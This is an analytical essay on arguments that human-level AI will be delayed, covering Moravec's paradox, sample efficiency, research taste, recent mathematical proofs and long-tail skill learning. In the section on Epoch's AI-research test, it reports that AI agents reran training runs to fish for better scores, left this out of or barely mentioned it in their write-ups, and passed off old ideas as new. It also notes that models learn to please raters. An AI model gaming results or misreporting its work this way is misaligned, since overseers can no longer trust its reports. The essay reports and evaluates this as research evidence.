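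Progress since 2019 has also weakened Zador's conclusion. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become fluent and solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, without being redesigned to resemble a mammal's brain. His claim has held up better for his other examples, which were building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher.

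### Learning without rules

Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write down every rule, and the expert systems of the 1980s failed largely because of it. In his 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor argued that computers had taken over work that people could reduce to explicit steps. They had not taken over work that called for flexibility, judgement and common sense, he argued, because nobody could state the steps.

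Autor saw two ways around this. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until a machine no longer needed the skill, as when warehouse machines carry shelves to the packers along marked routes. Or they could show a machine many examples and let it find the pattern. He was cautious about learning from examples, noting that a program that recognizes chairs only by their appearance may have trouble with toilets and traffic cones, which look a bit like chairs. A person thinks about what a chair is for and can tell that a traffic cone would be uncomfortable to sit on.

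Image recognition had already begun to change when he wrote this. In 2012 a neural network entered a yearly contest to name the main object in photographs. It had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures, without being given descriptions of what objects look like. With five guesses allowed per picture, it missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox but no longer do. The main ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but weren't practical until suitable computer chips existed.

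Language was a harder case, because understanding a sentence often depends on knowing how the world works. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example in 1972: the city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. "They" means the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, known as Winograd schemas, as an alternative to Alan Turing's conversational test. Its designers hoped that a program would need common sense to pass, since word statistics would be little help with two nearly identical sentences.

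For a while the test looked like a barrier. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the pronouns right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar problems were scoring over 90%, close to human performance. Two of the test's designers later helped write its history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

The 2019 models had little common sense. They could choose between two meanings of a pronoun but could not hold a conversation, so anyone who took the test as a measure of general understanding would have been badly misled. This supports Mitchell's complaint about naming tests after human abilities. But the same approach, with much more data and computing power, later produced models that converse and answer ordinary questions sensibly. Recognising in 2019 that a pronoun test doesn't measure common sense would have given little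 warning of this progress.

So machines can learn a skill even if people can't explain how they do it. Machines need examples to learn from, and the argument that human-level AI will arrive late has to be that they need too many.

### How much practice a machine needs

Sample efficiency means how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. People seem to need far less than AI does. Newman says that frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are roughly words. A person who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 80 years would read about four billion words, less than a two-thousandth of ten trillion.

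Computing power does not appear to explain the gap. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations a second, or 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> over the first 30 years of life (about a billion seconds). By his estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation and much more data, yet the brain still beat them at many things. The brain's methods of learning must therefore be better in some respects, though not in all, since no person can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

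Newman's best-known comparison is with driving. He says a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's robotaxis had logged millions of hours when he wrote in 2025, and the company was still working up to motorways and snow. With round figures of 100 hours for the teenager and one million for the fleet, the machine needs 10,000 times as much practice, which is the ratio in Newman's subtitle.

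The comparison leaves out most of what the teenager knows. A reader replied that a human takes about fifteen years to learn to drive, counting from birth. By then a teenager has learned to judge distances, recognise a dog and guess that a child may be following a ball into the road. Fifteen years at 14 waking hours a day come to about 77,000 hours, and counting all of them cuts the ratio from 10,000 to about 13. The lower ratio understates the gap because most of those hours had nothing to do with traffic, while the higher one overstates it because it ignores what the teenager learned before starting to drive. If Zador is right, evolution had also given the teenager a head start before birth.

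Comparing a robotaxi fleet's total driving hours with the hours a teenager needs to learn has other problems. The total includes hours driven after the system had learned to drive and omits the simulated driving its developers also use, so it doesn't measure how much practice the system needed. Robotaxis also have to meet a higher standard than a new driver who has just passed a test. And a company can copy a trained driving system into as many cars as it likes, while every ten thousand teenagers need another million hours of practice between them.

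Poor sample efficiency should therefore delay AI mainly where examples are scarce or slow to produce. Text and photographs are plentiful, but long projects produce examples slowly. Newman writes that developers train a model on complex tasks by letting it try and then adjusting it according to whether it succeeded, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. Learning this way is very slow if each attempt lasts a month.

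Some people reply that language models do learn quickly from a few examples in a prompt. Newman suspected that such examples only bring out something the model had already learned in training. He pointed to models' poor performance on the harder versions of ARC-AGI, visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a couple of examples. He admitted that inexperience with pixelated pictures might partly explain this, and the models he had in mind are now more than a year old.

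### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers collected embarrassing AI mistakes from social media to work out which basic abilities to test. They then wrote new questions, each of which at least one of five models had to fail at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a failure look absurd. For each question they wrote variants that changed the names, order or layout but required the same ability, and kept only variants that some model had failed. Four people tried each original question with pen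 and paper. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the question and its variants. They dropped many more for ambiguity or other faults, and ended up with 136 groups of four questions.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. To measure whether a model would be right every time, Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%.

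Under this rule, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time if its mistakes fell at random. The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. The high share is partly due to the exam's content, since 58% of the questions included a picture, but visual perception was still the weak point. More time to reason didn't help much with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following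 questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

On the original questions, people were most accurate at vision and least accurate at mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 types of question, human and machine accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. This looks like Moravec's paradox in 2026, but the researchers had chosen questions that seemed easy for people and that some model had failed. They had therefore excluded the same tasks that Narayanan says everyone excludes, so we can't generalize the correlation from this collection of AI's blind spots to other tasks.

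The selection of questions also matters for the other results. A model that fails 3% of these questions would presumably fail a smaller share of ordinary simple ones. But 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection had finished, so the researchers did not pick the questions to defeat those models in particular.

People also made many mistakes. They got 91% of the final original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores on the whole exam. Nobody tested people for consistency, but if their mistakes were random, a person who answered each of the four questions in a group once would get all four right only about 68% of the time. A careful person who could check their work might do much better, and people probably make fewer absurd mistakes than careless ones. Still, these results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models, even on questions chosen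 to expose AI's weaknesses.

They also don't reveal many skills that the models lack entirely. Nearly every model got at least one answer right in almost every group, and a model that failed one question usually succeeded on its close variants. Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. Unreliability can still prevent AI from doing a job, particularly when one mistake ruins a long piece of work, but it seems easier to fix than a missing ability that nobody has thought of. Unreliability has also been falling quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the consistency measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%.

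The exam provides much less evidence about common sense, since only 16 of its 544 questions test common-sense and physical reasoning, though others touch on it. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. The Winograd schemas were supposed to rule out this kind of shortcut, and one would worry about the same shortcut in an accountant who had seen a million normal taxi receipts.

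### Robots in the kitchen

Moravec was writing about moving as well as seeing, and the shortage of examples is most obvious for movement. The internet has trillions of words but almost no records of the forces and finger positions involved in picking up a wet plate, so robot developers have to collect much of that data themselves, often by having a person steer the robot through a task.

Even so, robots can now do some of the chores that used to illustrate the paradox. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. That November it reported that a newer system, which also learned from its own attempts, could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from these attempts more than doubled the amount of work the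 robots completed and roughly halved their failure rate. But the company was reporting on its own robots, and the few chores it covered are far less varied than the problems a plumber can handle.

Erdil expected jobs such as plumbing, car repair and surgery to be automated later than research or programming. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from such predictions, because vision also looked hard until a breakthrough came, and robotics might have a similar one. Clumsy robots could delay AGI as Metaculus defines it, but they would not directly delay it under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work.

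## Taste and judgement: skills with no answer key

Office work has hidden skills too. An editor can tell that one of two correct sentences is better, and a scientist can tell that a project isn't worth another month, though they may not be able to say why. They are using taste, the ability to judge which of several acceptable options is better, or which problem is worth working on, when there is no rule or test to go by.

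People can't explain how they recognise a dog, but they agree about which photographs show one, so researchers could easily label examples for a network. Research proposals are harder to label because experts disagree about them, results take months or years, and nobody finds out how most of the rejected ones would have turned out. So even if machines can learn any skill from enough good examples, they may learn taste late because good examples of it are scarce.

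### Why taste is hard to train

Developers teach language models many complex skills by reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A test or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

In a common version of step 3, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the adjustment for each attempt depends on

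(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing, so the reward has to separate better attempts from worse ones. Scoring an attempt also has to be quick and use few resources, because training repeats it a great many times.

In programming and mathematics, the reward used to train a model can come from a test. A computer runs the program, or a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of the proof. But a test covers only what its designers put into it. If a tidy program and a messy one both pass, they get the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't favour tidy code.

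Where no test exists, developers can ask people to compare answers, train a separate model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The model being trained may then learn to please the raters instead of doing the job well. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) blame this kind of training for making models too lenient when they assess others' work.

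Expert raters also disagree a lot. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Pooling opinions helps, but it can take many experts. Suppose each expert picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would need about 65 experts to be right 95% of the time. If each expert were right 90% of the time, three would be enough. Adding experts doesn't correct mistakes they all share, such as favoring one kind of project because it is in fashion.

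The best evidence about a research direction comes from following it. That can take months, and the result can still mislead, since a good idea may fail in badly run experiments. Developers could run many projects at once. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, each AI agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars. Ten thousand such projects would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a large AI company could afford. But however much computing they bought, developers would have to wait until 2031 to find out whether other scientists were still using an idea that year.

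### Agents left to do research

Epoch tested whether AI could match a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that technique and had no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

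By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much its technique slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't report its own at all. Both also presented old ideas as new.

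The human method was probably in the training data of newer models, which did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, so some of the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea rather than having one. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. That looks like a failure of taste, because the method works and a researcher has to judge whether disappointing results are the fault of the idea or the experiments.

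The comparison is harsh because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, and most researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. Epoch also used only one such method.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test. They gave AI agents the central questions from papers that two groups of researchers had written but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The two groups then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

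The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, which surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agent working on personas then settled on an approach after five hours, though it had planned about 42 hours of exploration. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that the first agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

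The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fourteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended acceptance. So the model could recognise many flaws but was bad at judging which ones mattered, or when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to provide the reward in training. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

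Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had no option to report that they had failed, which may have made them more likely to write papers with negative results. The paper acknowledges that its core team, which includes Narayanan, is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Not all of the wider group of coauthors accept that the agents lacked taste. Some blame poor logic or a tendency to stick with a first idea. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so those failures were not unique to one model. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered its performance in Epoch's test.

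All these models had successors by the end of the year. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's own staff do, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the next versions and four other models. None met the standard for an employee. These were the most capable public models, though a model can miss that standard for many reasons besides poor taste.

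### Writing and code

Taste in writing is easier to study, because readers can compare two passages in minutes without knowing who wrote them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while ordinary readers were divided.

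Then the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author. The experts now preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality. This counts against the view that machines cannot acquire taste in prose. At least for short passages, the models had lacked a few books' worth of the right examples. But those authors had already decided what a good sentence was, and the model learned to write more like them. Someone who wants a good new style can't use this method, because there are no complete works in that style to train on.

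Programming allows a direct comparison between a test and a person's judgement. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR took AI-written solutions that had passed the automatic tests for real software problems and showed them to maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a shared program. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human work too.

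A forecaster who relied on the test scores would have thought these models about twice as useful as the maintainers did. The models may have been capable of better work, since they had one try each, whereas a human programmer would have received comments and revised the code. The solutions also came from models of 2024 and 2025. Bad taste was only part of the problem, since some code that passed its tests still didn't work properly.

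### The proofs of autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI has acquired some taste comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, on the usual assumptions, no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation for many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove it for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way to encode information so that a simple test can detect errors. It was neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness".

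A system without any judgement probably couldn't have found such a proof. Suppose a proof takes 50 decisions, each with ten options, only one of which works. Someone choosing at random would succeed once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts, while someone who chose correctly 90% of the time would succeed about once in 200. Real proofs allow detours and backtracking, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a proof checker isn't enough if the system can't tell which steps are worth trying.

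However, a proof checker makes mediocre judgement much more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and made progress on about one in eleven. That is an impressive result in mathematics, because a computer can pick out many of the correct proofs. If a laboratory received 4,000 research proposals and one in eleven was good, it would need someone with taste to find the good ones.

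People had also decided which problems were worth solving. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that since the late 1970s complexity theorists had regarded this as a warm-up for their most famous open problem. The two companies' systems settled it on the same day because people had agreed for decades that it mattered.

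The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human help. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person made some of the early choices about direction, the ones that depend most on taste. One case isn't enough to tell whether Claude needed that guidance.

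In December Alpöge announced results on a long list of the major problems in number theory. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, quotes Alpöge as saying that the key was finding "the right definition". Choosing a good definition in mathematics is almost purely a matter of taste, because a definition can't be true or false and mathematicians value it for how much it simplifies. If an AI recognised this one as right, it has a kind of judgement that sceptics had reason to expect would come late. Alpöge's announcement did not make clear who recognised it, and Woit could not find the definition itself.

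### Solving and understanding

Some mathematicians think these successes miss the point of their subject. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding because it required new insight, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the answer without that insight or the work of simplifying and teaching it.

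A story in Gowers (2026), *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, illustrates the distinction. At about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but while looking at the gaps between successive cubes he discovered a general rule about what happens when you keep taking differences between powers. He would have earned nothing for this discovery if the only reward had been for proving the theorem.

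The October proofs had the faults one would expect from a system rewarded for being correct. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and Aaronson thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. But a model may have better taste than its work suggests if nobody has asked it to use that taste. When Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof, he got one, as his co-blogger reports in Gasarch (2026), *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

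Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives another reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He may be right about the future of mathematics. But forecasting depends more on whether AI can choose what to work on next without a list of famous problems, and neither he nor the medallists settle that.

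Several mathematicians expect taste and judgement to remain their part of the job. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want their profession to reorganise itself around understanding, judgement and vision. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject instead of what will happen to it. That is a sensible attitude, but it isn't evidence that AI lacks a skill. Even if people keep the right to decide which mathematics is interesting, AI could become better than they are at predicting what they will find interesting.

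### Training on the verdicts of experts

Developers can try to train taste directly instead of waiting for it to emerge. Scientists leave records of their judgements in what they publish and cite, and several groups have trained models on these records.

Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers had received many more citations, using only their titles and abstracts. The training data contained about 720,000 pairs, each matched by field and period. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before this training. It did about as well on papers published in 2025, after the period the training covered. Training also raised its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher, from 77% to 88%.

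They then used a smaller judge of this kind as the reward for training a model that proposes research ideas. In 81.5% of cases, a panel of three other AI models chose the trained model's idea over one from the same model before training. This is weak evidence of taste, since no scientist rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. The model may have learned only to produce ideas that AI judges rate highly.

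Gong and colleagues reduced recent articles from eight social sciences to short pitches, with the methods, results and names removed. The model had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, they also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the pitches. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%, while a small model trained on about 4,500 earlier articles reached 59.2%. Training one of the models they used cost about $10 per field.

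The contest favoured the model, so its win over human taste is less striking than it seems. Where an article is published depends on its data, its methods and the habits of particular journals, as well as on its idea. A model trained on thousands of articles can learn those habits, while an editor shown only the idea may instead be judging whether it is good. The experts also barely agreed with one another, so a majority vote of about three people per pitch could not be very reliable.

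The result still weakens the argument that taste will delay human-level AI. To reach human level, AI only has to match human taste, and people appear to be poor judges of research ideas when they assess one pitch at a time. The thousands of noisy decisions that a field makes over the years contain more information than most individual experts can use, and a model can learn from all of them.

But a model trained this way learns what a field already rewards. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. A model trained on early citations would have given those papers low scores, even though they are the ones for which good taste would have been most valuable. Predicting that reviewers will like a paper is also much easier than knowing whether to continue a failing project. Scientists rarely write down the directions they abandoned or why, so no archive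 records those decisions.

### Whether judgement transfers

AI companies can produce almost unlimited training tasks in mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answers. If the judgement models learn there carries over to work that nobody can check, the shortage of good examples of taste hardly matters. Otherwise, developers will have to collect such examples field by field, and forecasts based on progress in mathematics will give dates for human-level AI that are too early.

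There is a decent case that judgement learned on problems with checkable answers will carry over to problems without them. A proof checker checks only the finished proof, so a model has to learn for itself which half-formed ideas deserve more effort. Knowing when to give up on an approach seems to be much the same skill in a laboratory. Judgement about research also appears to have a general component. When Tong and colleagues trained a model only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose from 64% to 71% in physics and from 80% to 83% in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% overall, almost as high as their best model.

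Gong and colleagues found the opposite. The leading models they tested had extensive training in reasoning but did little better than chance at placing management ideas. Letting GPT-5.5 reason at length made it no more accurate in any of the eight fields. A model they trained by reinforcement learning to reason its way to a verdict did worse than one trained only to match pitches with outcomes. One would expect these results if taste is mostly accumulated experience, which more thinking cannot replace.

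The two studies' results may differ because picking the more cited of two papers, when one has far more citations, is easier than sorting bare ideas into four tiers. Neither study directly tests whether skill transfers from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one. Tong and colleagues showed that taste learned from citations in one field helps in another, but citations are a kind of answer key. GPT-5.4 may have learned to predict citations from reading a great deal about science rather than from practice on mathematics and code.

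The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are better evidence against transfer, because their agents were excellent at programming and still didn't start again when they should have. But those agents date from the summer, and the mathematical results came in the autumn from a different, unreleased model. Nobody has published a test of that model on an open-ended research question.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Their forecast is right only if either transfer or direct training on expert judgement works within about a year. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models and more papers. If judgement does transfer, the new agents should abandon bad directions early and find better ones without special training in research. If the agents are much better at mathematics than Opus 4.8 but still spend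 six days adding caveats to a bad idea, the case that taste will take longer will be much stronger.

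## The long tail of rare skills and situations

Developers could collect examples of good taste field by field for a few dozen fields, but doing the same for a million small, rarely used skills would be much harder. An accountant spends most of the year on ordinary tax returns, but one client dies halfway through the tax year, another loses her receipts when her cellar floods, and a third was paid in a currency that no longer exists. The accountant may never see any of these problems again, but will see others just as odd next month. Such cases form a long tail, meaning that each is rare but together they make up a large share of all cases.

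### A model with a million skills

Suppose human work requires N skills, ranked from most to least often needed, and people need the k-th skill with frequency proportional to 1/k. They then need the second skill half as often as the first, and the thousandth skill 1/1000 as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.

If AI has learned the n commonest skills, the share of occasions it can handle is

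(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

Each sum is close to the natural logarithm of its number of terms, plus 0.58. If N is a million, the sum for all the skills is about 14.4 and the sum for the 1,000 most common is about 7.5, so those 1,000 skills cover 52% of occasions. The 10,000 most common cover 68%. Covering 90% takes about 237,000 skills, and covering the last 10% takes the remaining three quarters of the list. Someone who tested an AI on a random sample of work might see it handle two thirds of the sample and conclude that it was two thirds of the way to human level, even though it had only 1% of the skills.

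This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted human skills or agreed on what counts as one, and the answer changes a lot if the frequencies fall more steeply. The table shows how many skills out of a million AI would need under four assumptions.

| Frequency of the k-th skill | To cover 50% of occasions | To cover 90% | To cover 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 750 | 237,000 | 866,000 |
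| 1/k<sup>1.083</sup> | 100 | 83,000 | 760,000 |
| 1/k<sup>1.24</sup> | 9 | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| 1/k<sup>2</sup> | 1 | 6 | 61 |

In the bottom row, rare skills hardly matter because 61 skills cover 99% of the work. A forecaster is most likely to go wrong in the row above it, where AI would reach 90% after learning 3,000 skills but would then need about a hundred times as many to reach 99%.

The time needed to learn the tail also depends on whether AI learns at a steady pace. With frequencies of 1/k and the same number of new skills each year, the last 10% of occasions would take three quarters of the total time. But if the number of skills doubled every year, each doubling would cover about another five percentage points of occasions. AI would go from 1,000 skills to a million in ten years, and the last 10% of occasions would take only about two of those years. So a long tail makes forecasts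 too early only if learning doesn't speed up enough to compensate.

### Evidence from language models

As developers make language models larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, following a power law: each tenfold increase in size removes about the same percentage of the avoidable error. Yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained both facts with a long tail:

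1. Predicting text takes a great many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. The k-th most useful quantum comes into play with a frequency proportional to 1/k<sup>1+α</sup>, where α is some positive number.
3. Models learn the quanta in order of frequency, because the common ones reduce the error most.
4. After n quanta, the avoidable error that remains comes from all the rarer ones, which add up to an amount proportional to 1/n<sup>α</sup>.

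On this account, the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. If a model needs the same number of examples to learn each quantum, the amount of text it must train on before it learns the n-th is proportional to n<sup>1+α</sup>, because examples of rarer skills appear less often in the text.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial puzzles. Solving each one meant working out whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even sum. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. Small neural networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, while their average error fell smoothly.

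The results for real language were less clear. In a family of models called Pythia, error fell with model size at a rate that implies frequencies of 1/k<sup>1.083</sup>. Michaud and colleagues then took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same internal machinery, such as predictions that continued a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell roughly as 1/k<sup>1.24</sup>, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. These exponents are the two middle rows of the table, where nine tenths of the work takes 83,000 skills at the first exponent and 3,000 at the second. This measurement is too rough for a forecaster to work out how long the tail is, and it describes text on the internet, where people write down little of what an accountant does.

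The power law doesn't prove that there are separate skills either. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measurable features of text, such as how quickly the correlation between two words fades as they get further apart, to predict how fast error falls with more data. Its predictions closely matched experiments, which suggests that a power law can have more than one explanation.

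*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether language models learn in steps. The researchers tracked the error on individual words in context over more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion parameters. The error on a word typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, and went flat again. The times of these drops followed a power law, with many words learned early and progressively fewer later. The researchers could reconstruct the overall error curve from these times alone. Language models therefore seem to learn in steps spread along a long tail. However, a word is not a skill, and a model may learn a word late because it needs several skills at once.

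Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training text, giving more weight to passages with words that the model was about to learn. Its error then fell 11% faster. The gain is modest, but it means that developers don't have to wait for a model to learn rare skills in their natural order. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls as training continues, so real models learn the rare skills in the tail faster than the theory implies.

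*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers run short of new text. It assumes that training on the same text again adds no new rare skills. Under that assumption, making a model larger stops helping once it has learned everything the text has enough examples of.

### What it takes to learn something rare

Rare examples are hard to learn from even when they appear in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers a system that learns to label things such as photographs of birds, where some kinds of picture are common and others appear only once. From a single example, the learner cannot distinguish a kind that will appear again from a one-off. Feldman proved that when the tail is long, the learner can get close to the lowest possible error only by memorising the labels of all these examples, including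 the one-offs. This is because the kinds that appear about once per training set, though individually unimportant, together account for many of the cases the learner will meet later.

In one worked example, a learner trains on 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the training set. A learner that ignores them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

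The proof applies only when the learner cannot infer the label of an unfamiliar kind of example from the kinds it knows, because otherwise it would not need to memorise anything. A survey of the subject, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a concept's rarity affects AI systems that connect pictures with words. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, counted how often each occurred in five large collections of captioned pictures, and tested how well 34 models handled it. Accuracy rose steadily only when the number of examples grew exponentially. If each tenfold increase in examples added ten percentage points, a model that recognises something 60% of the time would need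 a thousand times as many examples to reach 90%. More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections, and the same ones tended to be rare in all of them, so combining the collections would not have helped much.

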